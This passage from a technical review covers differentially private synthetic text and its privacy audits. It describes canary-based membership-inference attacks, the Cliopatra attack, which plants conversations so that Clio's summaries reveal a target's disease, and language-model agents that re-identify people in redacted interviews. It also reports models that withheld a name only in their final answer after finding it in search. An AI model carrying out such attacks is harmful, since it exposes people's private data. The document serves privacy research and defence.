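### Smaller groups and false findings

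DP can make a model less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Ramesh and colleagues measured how often their classifiers missed a diagnosis, then added up the gaps between each racial or ethnic group's rate and the overall rate. The total was 0.35 with real notes, 0.39 with synthetic notes made without DP, and 0.53 with DP synthetic notes at ε = 8. The corresponding gap between the sexes was 0.04 with both real and DP notes.

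The gap widened even though the researchers specified each synthetic patient's ethnicity and sex in the generator's prompt to keep the proportions realistic. Including the right number of patients from a small group doesn't help much if their notes are less accurate. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, lets data holders run this kind of comparison themselves.

Synthetic records can also lead researchers to see differences that don't exist. Suppose two wards each have 500 patients and a true complication rate of 10%. By chance alone, the number of complications in each ward has a standard deviation of about 6.7. If a DP method adds noise with a standard deviation of 12 to each count and writes records to match, the total standard deviation is about 13.7. Someone who treats these records as real and applies the usual 5% significance test will find a difference between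 the wards about 34% of the time. Generating more records makes the problem worse, because each one enters the test as a new patient.

*Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024) tested five DP generators on real medical data and simulated data. It applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, to the synthetic data they produced. Many of the tests produced far too many false positives, especially when ε was 1 or less. The study used tables, but the same error could occur if someone counted diagnoses in synthetic notes. A hospital that wants to support medical research should therefore let researchers check important findings against the real records.

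### Private information in public training data

All of these text generators start with a model trained on public text, mostly from the web. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether such training should count as privacy-preserving. They warn that calling the resulting models "private" could harm people and weaken public trust in DP. For example, a relative might have described a patient's illness on a blog. The model may have memorised the post, which the hospital's ε doesn't cover.

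Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that existing benchmarks show how well pretrained models handle sensitive subjects that rarely appear on the web. *SynBench* measured contamination, the overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data, by searching for exact copies of its private records in RedPajama, a public collection used as a stand-in for Llama's training data. Datasets with more copies tended to have higher MAUVE scores under DP (rank correlation 0.76). Even PsyTAR, which researchers can get only by signing a data use agreement, had an estimated overlap of 9.5%. But the datasets also differ in size, length and subject, so the correlation doesn't establish that the overlap caused the higher scores.

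A controlled experiment suggests that a model's having already seen the sentences has only a small effect. The researchers used OLMo-2, whose training data is public, and found that the data contained 58% of the HoC sentences. They then built training sets of 4,000 sentences, with the share OLMo-2 had already seen ranging from none to all, and fine-tuned 303 generators at ε = 4. They scored the resulting text on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 matches training on the real sentences. The scores were about 39 to 44 when OLMo-2 had seen none of the sentences, and 1.3 to 3.4 points higher when it had seen all of them, depending on the classifier and how the researchers combined its runs.

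This increase is far smaller than most of the losses in *SynBench*'s main results, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain why reviews are so much easier than specialised text. A model's general familiarity with a subject may matter more than whether it has read the exact sentences. The effect of contamination could be larger for bigger models, which memorise more, or for text that appears many times online.

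Researchers can avoid the benchmark problem by using text that models are very unlikely to have seen. Ramesh and colleagues had access to a confidential collection of 3.1 million notes, mostly by child-protection caseworkers in a US county. Their classifiers predicted which of five types of contact each note recorded. Accuracy was 86% with real notes, 80% with synthetic notes made without DP, 68% at ε = 8 and 65% at ε = 4. Adding DP at ε = 8 therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points, whereas adding it at ε = 10 to Kurakin and colleagues' LoRA generator lowered accuracy on film reviews by less than one point.

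Testing on text the model hasn't seen makes the measurements more trustworthy, but it doesn't answer the objection about privacy, because the underlying model may still have memorised private information from the web. The guarantee for the new text can also be weaker than it sounds. Some real names from the child-protection notes appeared in the synthetic notes. Ramesh and colleagues tracked eight names and found that most, but not all, became less frequent under DP. The presence of these names doesn't necessarily violate the guarantee, which covers single notes, because a family's name can appear in many notes and a model can learn common names from public text.

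### A guarantee that covers only one step

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, took another approach to avoiding contamination. They collected Reddit posts about poverty and financial hardship, most of them written after the training data for GPT-4 and Phi-4 ended. They treated 8,948 of these posts as private and used them to generate synthetic ones:

1. Mask obvious identifiers in each private post, then have a summarising model write several short versions and keep five.
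2. Score each version by its similarity to the private post, add noise to the scores, and choose the version with the highest result.
3. Have a language model write a variation of the chosen version, then a variation of that.
4. Remove outputs that are too similar to the private posts or that look memorised, and mask identifiers again.

The formal guarantee covers only the noisy choice in step 2 among five versions, all of which summarise the same private post. If someone wrote about losing a job at a cannery while their daughter had leukaemia, every version might mention both facts, and adding noise to the choice would not hide them. Step 4 also compares the outputs with the private posts without adding noise. The proof applies only to ε values up to 1, but some experiments use 2 and 4, and the main results use no noise. The process as a whole therefore doesn't satisfy DP at the ε values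 given.

This probably explains why the method seems to work so well under strict privacy settings. With GPT-2 or a smaller version of it as the generator, accuracy at predicting the next word stayed stable as ε fell from 4 to 1, while DP fine-tuning achieved only about 5%. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 and the similarity scores range from 0 to 1, so the choice is almost random. The text remains useful because all five versions contain information from the private post.

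Using that information helps most when the model is unfamiliar with the subject. With GPT-4o mini as the generator and no noise added, the method that uses the information reached 32.8% next-word accuracy on the Reddit posts, compared with 19.9% for private evolution. On medical abstracts, the two methods were almost equal, at 36.1% and 35.8%.

The method may still protect people in practice. When Ma and Rajtmajer ran three membership inference attacks on the Reddit version made with Phi-4, none did much better than chance. But a hospital using the method could not promise its patients any particular ε.

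## Attacks and audits on released text

Ma and Rajtmajer's attacks on their synthetic Reddit posts did little better than chance, but a stronger attack might have worked. An audit is an attack that a data holder or researcher runs on a release to measure how much it leaks. It gives a lower bound on leakage, since the release may leak more than the attack detects. A DP guarantee is an upper bound that holds for every possible attack. If an audit measures more leakage than the stated ε and δ allow, the guarantee is false.

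### What an audit measures

Suppose hospital staff write 200 fake notes and plant a random 100 of them, the canaries, among the real notes before generating the synthetic corpus. The other 100 are controls. The staff then run an attack that scores all 200 notes and flags those that seem to have been in the source. If it flags 40% of the canaries and 5% of the controls, planting a note made a flag eight times as likely. When δ = 0, DP allows a factor of at most e^ε, so the true ε must be at least ln 8, or about 2.1, and a claim of ε = 1 would fail the audit.

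The result also has to allow for chance. Even if the attack flagged every canary and no controls, the staff could be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate was below about 3%, which would put ε at about 3.5 or more. An audit of this size therefore could not disprove a claim of ε = 10, even if the generator had no privacy protection.

### Attacks that use only the synthetic text

Earlier audits of language models usually gave the attacker access to the model. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could learn from synthetic text alone. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B, an open model, without DP on 43,296 film review excerpts and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. Each model then generated as many texts as it had trained on. For each collection, the researchers made 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them in the training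 data, with 12 copies of each in the main test.

One attack looked for synthetic texts that resembled a canary in wording or meaning. Another counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the synthetic corpus and used the counts to calculate how probable the canary's wording was. To correct for phrases that are common anyway, both attacks compared the result with results for corpora from four other models, two of which had been trained on that canary.

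The table shows how often each attack scored a random canary higher than a random control, so guessing would give 50%. The canaries here were real excerpts that the researchers had held back from the training data.

| Attack | Film reviews | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With access to the generator | 91% | 99% |
| Synthetic text only, word pairs | 74% | 68% |
| Synthetic text only, similar wording | 60% | 59% |
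| Synthetic text only, similar meaning | 59% | 57% |

An attacker who wants to accuse or expose someone must keep false alarms rare. When the word-pair attack wrongly flagged only 1% of controls, it correctly identified 10% of the film canaries and 5% of the news canaries. These results assume an attacker who knows the training procedure and all the private data except the canaries. That is reasonable for an audit, but few outsiders would know that much.

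The best canary depends on what the attacker can see. Stranger canaries made the attack work better when the attacker had access to the generator, but when the attacker had only the synthetic text, the attack did no better than guessing on the strangest ones. The generator had memorised them, but a prompt for an ordinary film review was unlikely to produce anything similar.

Meeus and colleagues therefore began their canaries with words from a real text and ended them with unlikely words written by a model. The familiar opening makes the generator more likely to start writing something similar, and the strange ending is easier to memorise. With 16 copies of each film canary, the word-pair attack scored 76% on this design, 74% on real excerpts and 67% on wholly artificial text. But when the attack could wrongly flag only 1% of controls, it detected 7% of the mixed canaries and 10% of the real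 excerpts.

### Training a second model to find canaries

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, built a stronger attack, which replaces the word-pair counts with a full language model. Their audit has five steps:

1. Ask Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, to invent 6,000 emails like those of an energy company around the year 2000. A higher temperature makes them stranger.
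2. Plant 3,000 of these canaries in a training set of about 466,000 Enron emails, and keep the other 3,000 as controls. With ten copies of each canary, they replace 6.4% of the training set.
3. Fine-tune Gemma 3 12B on the mixture with LoRA.
4. Sample 100,000 synthetic emails from the fine-tuned model.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on the synthetic emails, and measure how much more probable this makes each canary and each control.

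The researchers repeated the audit with other canaries, including real Enron emails and strings of random tokens. None of these runs used DP. The table shows the share of canaries that each attack caught using only the synthetic emails. An attacker who guessed would catch 1% in the first two columns of results and 10% in the third.

| Canary | Copies | Word pairs, 1% false alarms | Second model, 1% false alarms | Second model, 10% false alarms |
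| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented email, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| Invented email, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Real Enron email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| Invented email, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Invented email, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.6% |

The word-pair attack found almost nothing here, partly because this version had no comparison corpora. A data holder relying on it would have concluded that the emails were safe. The second model also completed more canaries than controls when given their openings, so the synthetic emails revealed some of the canaries' content as well as their presence.

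The pseudocode for step 5 also includes the canaries in the second model's training data, which would ruin the test. But according to the written description, that model trains only on synthetic emails, and the low scores for canaries with three copies support this.

Mitchell and colleagues also express leakage as μ, the measure from Gaussian differential privacy. For the invented emails at temperature 2 with ten copies, the synthetic text gave a μ of 2.5. This is the highest value over many cut-offs, and the two detection rates in the table correspond to about 1.9 and 1.7. An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model could perfectly separate canaries like these from the controls, which gave a μ of 7.2, the highest value the test could report.

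With three copies, the μ estimated from the text was at most 0.7. Gaussian noise at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 would allow about as much leakage, yet this generator had no privacy protection, so a low audit result is poor evidence of a low ε.

The only DP runs in the study were a side test on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, with one copy of each canary. The noise multiplier was 1/256, whereas the hospital group in the earlier example would need about 2.3 for ε = 3. Even on favourable assumptions, the formal guarantee allowed a μ of more than 400, which is no protection. In the shorter of two runs, this small amount of noise still brought measured leakage below μ = 1.35 for most types of canary. At that level, an attacker who catches 75% of canaries also wrongly flags 25% of controls. The researchers attacked only the model in these runs, not any text it might generate.

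So neither study shows how much text leaks when the generator has a meaningful DP guarantee. Yue and colleagues planted canaries at ε = 4, but they searched the synthetic reviews only for copied details, and both newer attacks can succeed even when no details are copied.

The hospital group could not repeat the Enron audit unchanged, because ten copies each of 3,000 canaries would make 30,000 fake notes, more than one for each of its 20,000 patients. Strange canaries also make the synthetic text worse, because the generator imitates them. The group could plant a few hundred and accept a less precise result, or train a separate generator just for the audit, which would roughly double the cost of training.

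### How text leaks without copying

Meeus and colleagues checked how much of each 50-word canary appeared in the synthetic film reviews. An average of 29.6 of its 49 word pairs appeared when the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it wasn't. For runs of four words, the averages were 4.9 and 4.1, and runs of eight almost never appeared in either case.

Training on a canary makes many of its words and phrases, and related ones, slightly more likely to appear in the synthetic text. No single synthetic review looks suspicious, but an attacker can add up the small changes across the whole corpus. Mitchell and colleagues compare this effect to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even when the text is unrelated to them.

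The signal is sometimes easier to see, as with the most exposed film canary, which contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row. The doubled phrase appeared in the synthetic corpus from the model under attack but in none of the four comparison corpora, including the two whose models had trained on the same canary. Even then, the longest copied passage was 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

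The harm to patients depends on what the attacker already knows. Membership inference tests a text the attacker has, so it mainly reveals that the text was in the source corpus. This matters if the corpus comes from an HIV clinic, where being a patient is itself sensitive. It matters less for a general hospital, unless the attacker can infer the diagnosis by testing several versions of a note that differ only in that detail.

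Releasing text leaks less than releasing the generator because anyone with the generator can produce the text and run the same attacks on it, and can also prompt the generator about a particular patient or get the exact probability it assigns to a sentence. In the film review experiment, a canary needed 16 copies in the training data to be about as detectable from the text as a canary with one or two copies was from the generator. The gap narrows as the data holder releases more text, since the word-pair attack improved with larger corpora. If the hospital group trains a generator under DP, the same ε covers both the generator and its output, so keeping the generator private adds protection that ε doesn't measure.

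It is still unclear which records synthetic text exposes most. The word-pair attack did best on fairly ordinary canaries, while the second-model attack did best on strange ones, though it did badly on random tokens. Even if the synthetic notes look typical, a hospital can't assume that its unusual patients are safe.

### Summaries with filters and no formal guarantee

Some companies release summaries of user conversations instead of synthetic conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in millions of conversations without employees having to read them. One model describes each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops small groups. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final check rates the summaries for privacy. Each step may catch private information that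 another misses, but there is no proven limit on how much gets through all of them.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *Cliopatra*, attacked a local copy of this system. The attacker knows a few facts about the target and plants conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and make the summary reveal information it should leave out. The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out the disease.

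When the system ran on Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65% of targets and was right in 98% of those cases. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, it named a disease for 17% of targets and was always right. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for about 24% of those targets.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The diseases it extracted were still always correct, so a few people remained badly exposed.

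The final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible rating. It apparently treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless because no name was attached. DP reduced the leak. Against Urania, a similar system with a formal DP guarantee, the attack was right in only 15% to 51% of the cases where it named a disease, even at a weak ε of 25.

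Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, gave feedback on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and limits on access to the system.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a pilot that let outside researchers use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only group summaries and counts, which Anthropic's staff had checked by hand. Anthropic later published these summaries and counts.

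Anthropic also asked a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to attack the summaries before publication. The testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and a description of the attacks that Anthropic wanted to rule out. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the testers could not identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's summary repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but plans to require substantially more users in each group.

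The audit did not test attacks that plant conversations in the data, because the testers worked from finished summaries. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The company reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled, placed in the right group and passed by both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send AI companies very large numbers of conversations.

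The attack succeeded much less often with 100,000 chats than with 1,000, which supports Anthropic's view that it would rarely work against a particular person. But that protection depends on how many conversations an attacker can plant and how much they know about a study, and both could change. A DP guarantee would hold no matter how many conversations the attacker planted.

### Re-identifying people in interview transcripts

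Removing names from transcripts has failed more directly. In December 2025, Anthropic published a partly redacted set of 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Lermen and colleagues took their interviews with scientists from this set. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, and used a language model with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the scientist. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

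The day after the release, Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their answers would not be personally attributed to them. The identified scientists could face consequences, because some of the interviews criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that employers or journals might forbid.

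In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They could not confirm the matches because the true identities are unknown. To measure accuracy, they had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit. Reviewers then redacted names and other direct identifiers.

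The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of these models have open weights, so no company can block their misuse. Three open models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Six of the models with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence.

These interviews are synthetic, but each one describes a particular person. Replacing real text with model-written text does little for privacy if each new text keeps one person's combination of facts. A DP generator can't reliably preserve such combinations.

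Wen and Li also tested several defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews. The table shows how often 12 model set-ups, most of them with web search, identified the right person.

| Defence | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Mask names and other standard identifiers | 62.0% |
| Mask, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
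| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

After standard masking, at least one attack set-up still identified 85.3% of the people. This figure is high partly because the researchers used only interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person. All 822 people had also posted a good deal about themselves online, so the results don't show how many ordinary patients an attacker could find. The results are more useful for comparing defences. Masking changes few words and misses ordinary phrases that describe a job, a project or a period of years.

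False details gave better protection, but they also damage the data. Several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the person. Instructions not to identify anyone were the most effective defence on average, but a data holder can't make an attacker use them. Some models also followed these instructions only in their final answer. In 37% of the cases where they withheld a name, it had already appeared in their search results.

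### How errors break a DP guarantee

A DP guarantee holds only if the software implements the algorithm analyzed in the proof. Suppose the hospital group's training code averages the gradients in each batch of 1,000 notes and then clips the average, instead of clipping each note's gradient first. The privacy calculation is based on one note changing the average by at most C/1,000, where C is the clipping limit. But one note with an enormous gradient could reverse the direction of the average and change the clipped result by up to 2C, so the noise could be 2,000 times too small. Training would run normally, and the software would report the same ε.

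Other mistakes can happen even when the training code is correct. If staff publish the random seed that produced the noise, an attacker may be able to recreate the noise and subtract it. Staff could also forget to count the training runs they used to choose settings toward the privacy budget.

In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code for a new way of training image classifiers under DP, with a stated guarantee of ε = 0.21 on a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained the classifier many times with and without one chosen image, then checked how well they could tell the two sets of models apart. They found that ε was at least 2.79. Under the stated guarantee, adding the image could make an outcome at most about 1.2 times as likely, apart from the small allowance for δ, but they found a factor of at least 16.

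That audit worked because the models were small enough to retrain many times and the researchers could examine them directly. Auditors of a synthetic corpus usually have only the text from one training run. They could easily miss a smaller error, such as the shuffling mismatch that can quadruple the true ε. Even without DP, the Enron emails leaked little about canaries that appeared three times, so auditors could not use a low result there to tell ε = 1 from ε = 4. The hospital group would need someone to check the code and the privacy calculation directly, and it could make this easier by using an established DP library and publishing its settings.

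## Measurements of scale against the needs of frontier training

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could use sensitive text in four ways. One is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which takes trillions of tokens on almost any subject. The other three are in later stages, which need far less text but of specific kinds: specialist knowledge, realistic user requests, and long records of people at work, from which an AI agent could learn to carry out tasks that last hours or days. A DP synthetic corpus suits some of these uses much better than others.

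### How much text frontier models use

Chinese companies publish more figures on the size of their training data than American companies do. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports continuing to train that model on about 15 trillion more, in a mixture of text and images. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models.

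Public text may not keep up with this demand. In a 2024 forecast cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, nine times the size of DeepSeek's corpus. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

A hospital's notes would barely reduce this shortage, with or without privacy protection. If the hospital group's 100,000 notes average 1,000 tokens each, they total 100 million tokens, and DeepSeek's corpus is 330,000 times as large. A developer would want the notes for their information about medical practice.

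Companies with popular AI products handle far more private text than other data holders. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Google's statement in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, which is nearly 100 times DeepSeek's corpus. Much of that is presumably model output or repeated documents and instructions, so the amount of new human writing is far smaller. Even so, these companies are the only data holders with enough private text to plausibly ease a shortage of pretraining data.

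### How many tokens the records yield

With DP inference, every generated token uses up some of the privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 records yield 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10, or five tokens per record. Separate batches don't add to ε if each person's data is in only one batch, so a million records would yield about 5 million tokens.

| Records, one per person | Synthetic tokens | Share of a 33-trillion-token corpus |
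| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 (the hospital group) | 100,000 | 0.0000003% |
| 1 million | 5 million | 0.000015% |
| 1 billion | 5 billion | 0.015% |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 40 billion | 0.12% |

Five tokens per record is a rule of thumb, and a data holder willing to spend more on computing could get more. Under Amin and colleagues' formula, with the settings they found to work well, a batch of s records can produce about 0.108 × s² tokens at ε = 10 and δ = 0.000001. Batches of 250 would yield 27 tokens per record. A single batch of all million records would yield 108 billion tokens, a third of one percent of DeepSeek's corpus. But each token would take a million runs of the model, and the total would be about as many runs as Google's products would perform in nearly three years at the May 2026 rate. The text would also be bland, since every word would come from an average over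 a million different records.

InvisibleInk's tighter clipping is a more practical improvement. If it cuts each record's influence on a token to one eighth of its previous level, the same formula allows 64 times as many tokens from batches of the same size. At the guide's rate, a million records would then yield 320 million tokens, which is still about a hundred-thousandth of the corpus.

### Unlimited text, limited information

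A DP fine-tuned generator has no such limit and could produce 33 trillion tokens at the same ε. But sampling doesn't use the records again, so the extra text can only repeat and recombine what the generator has already learned. Ponomareva and colleagues write that the benefit of each additional text diminishes.

With Gaussian noise, one can calculate a limit on what the generator learns about individuals. In the earlier example at ε = 10, the logarithm of the attacker's likelihood ratio averaged 2. That average also limits how much the output can reveal about one patient's notes to someone who already has everyone else's. The limit is 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the patients' notes share only general patterns, the limit for all 20,000 patients together is about 58,000 bits. That is 7 kilobytes of personal detail from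 notes that would fill several hundred megabytes, however much text the generator writes.

Synthetic text can preserve many more general patterns, because many patients' notes contribute to each one. But a pattern has to be common to be preserved, and experiments with facts suggest that the required frequency can be high. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes training GPT-2 for 15 passes over made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, so 60 isn't a general threshold, and a larger collection would allow bigger batches with less noise per example. The guarantee also covered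 single examples, whereas under a patient-level guarantee, repeating a fact in one patient's notes wouldn't help the model learn it.

The same researchers ran a more realistic test with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly products that didn't exist before 2020, then had it write articles on those 124 subjects. An automated checker compared each claim with the original article and found support for 32.9% of claims before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without DP. With DP, support was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model apparently learned no new facts at the stricter setting. The shortfall against ordinary fine-tuning at ε = 16 could be due to chance. DP fine-tuning did no detectable damage to the model's existing knowledge.

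Much of the value of Kurakin and colleagues' synthetic reviews came from the generator's public pretraining. This matters more for frontier developers than for the researchers who usually test synthetic text, because a frontier model already knows more than any open generator a hospital is likely to run. The model would gain from a hospital's synthetic notes only what the generator learned from the private ones, and it might also learn the generator's mistakes.

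### Pretraining under differential privacy

A company with enough private text could skip the synthetic corpus and pretrain a model directly on that text with DP-SGD. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how large such a model should be. A scaling law predicts how a model's error falls as developers add parameters, data and computing. Under DP, it must also account for ε and the number of people who contribute data.

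McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, using 18 levels of added noise. They recorded how error depended on model size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. Standard privacy accounting gives the noise needed for any ε, number of people and batch size, so they could predict the best way to use a given amount of computing without training every possible model.

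The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with DP, compared with about 10 billion without it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000, counting repeated passes over the same text. Smaller models did better because they leave more computation for large batches, which reduce the effect of the noise.

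More computation also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people at ε = 1, the error hardly fell beyond about 10²⁰ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. Reducing the error further requires more people or a higher ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take about 10²³ operations, an ε of about 10 and data from a billion people, each contributing one sequence of text.

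Kimi's K3 model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Models of this kind use only some of their parameters for each token, but DeepSeek's larger model still uses 49 billion. The scaling laws come from models with under a billion parameters, so they don't give exact requirements for a private model of that size. But the recipe for a billion-parameter model already requires data from about one-eighth of the world's population.

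Google used a revised version of these laws to train VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Google pretrained the 1-billion-parameter model on the same 13-trillion-token collection it had used for Gemma 2. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the collection. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

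That ε is low, but the privacy unit is a single sequence. Google's software could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately, so it offers little protection for a fact that appears on many web pages. Still, when Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model they tested sometimes reproduced the training text.

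The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The first three rows show results on standard tests, as reported by Sinha and colleagues. The last two rows, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, show the share of claims the checker found to be supported when the models wrote about subjects from recent Wikipedia articles.

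| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Claims supported, AI articles | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Claims supported, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 benefits from a newer training method as well as from the lack of noise, so DP isn't responsible for the whole gap. The tie on science articles is more striking because VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles, while GPT-2 is older than all of them. Sinha and colleagues put private training about five years behind ordinary training, and frontier models are thousands of times larger than Gemma 3 1B.

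No one appears to have pretrained a model larger than VaultGemma entirely under DP in 2026. The hallucination study published that September still used VaultGemma to represent private pretraining.

### Which form of access suits which need

DP synthetic corpora add little to bulk pretraining data. DP inference yields too few tokens, and a fine-tuned generator produces plenty of text, but that text contains little that a frontier developer doesn't already have. Pretraining directly under DP at a useful size would require data from more people than any hospital or bank has, and the result would still be years behind. A developer short of text would do better to license books, archives and other writing from willing owners, and to save private records for later stages of training.

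Realistic user requests are a much better match because they are short and come from very large numbers of people. In a service with 100 million users, a type of request made by one user in 100,000 would still get 1,000 votes, against noise of about 12 in the earlier ten-round example at ε = 1. A developer also needs relatively few requests, since 180,000 real ones were enough for Yu and colleagues' method to work well. The synthetic requests only need to show what people ask for. They don't need to teach the frontier model facts, and the developer can get good answers elsewhere.

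If the task is known in advance, direct DP training avoids the step of generating a synthetic corpus. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) takes this approach, fine-tuning a large code-completion model on private code, so nobody has to produce synthetic programs that still run. But developers can't inspect or label the data, and every new model trained on the same records uses more of the privacy budget. Yu and colleagues' comparison also showed that direct training isn't always more accurate.

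Federated learning is useful when records can't leave the places that hold them. A central server sends a copy of the model to each phone or hospital, which trains it on local records and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes, with clipping and added noise if a DP guarantee is needed. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, current production systems on phones reliably train only models with fewer than 100 million parameters, because phones have limited computing power and bandwidth. Models of that size can predict words for a keyboard but are tiny compared with frontier models.

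The twelve hospitals' computers are more powerful than phones, so they could train a larger model this way without pooling their notes. They would still have too few patients, because the noise has to hide each one among the same 20,000. Federated learning can also produce a DP synthetic corpus, which developers can read and use to train models far too large for a phone.

A DP synthetic corpus can convey specialist knowledge that is common across many patients' notes, such as how doctors lay out a discharge summary or which drugs they usually prescribe together. DP removes the unusual cases, which are often more valuable to a frontier developer, so the developer needs the real notes to learn from them.

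One way to use a hospital's notes is to work inside a secure research environment, where approved staff use them on the hospital's computers and nothing leaves without a check. This suits studies, small models and tests of finished models, but it suits frontier training poorly because few hospitals could house the equipment. Google used 2,048 chips to train VaultGemma, which has only a billion parameters. A model trained in the environment could also memorise the notes, as Ronaghi and colleagues' model did, so the hospital would have to keep the model inside or accept the risk of letting it leave.

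Trusted execution environments could relax the limit on equipment. These are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot look inside, and they decrypt records only for a program that outsiders have been able to inspect. Google has run a Gemma model in one to label transcripts from its Recorder app, releasing only DP counts of the labels. Ponomareva and colleagues consider training models and generating synthetic data in such environments promising but still mostly a research topic.

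The alternative is to license the raw notes, ideally with the patients' consent. This gives the developer everything in the notes, including the rare cases, and works with any training method. But only contracts, de-identification and the developer's security would then protect the patients.

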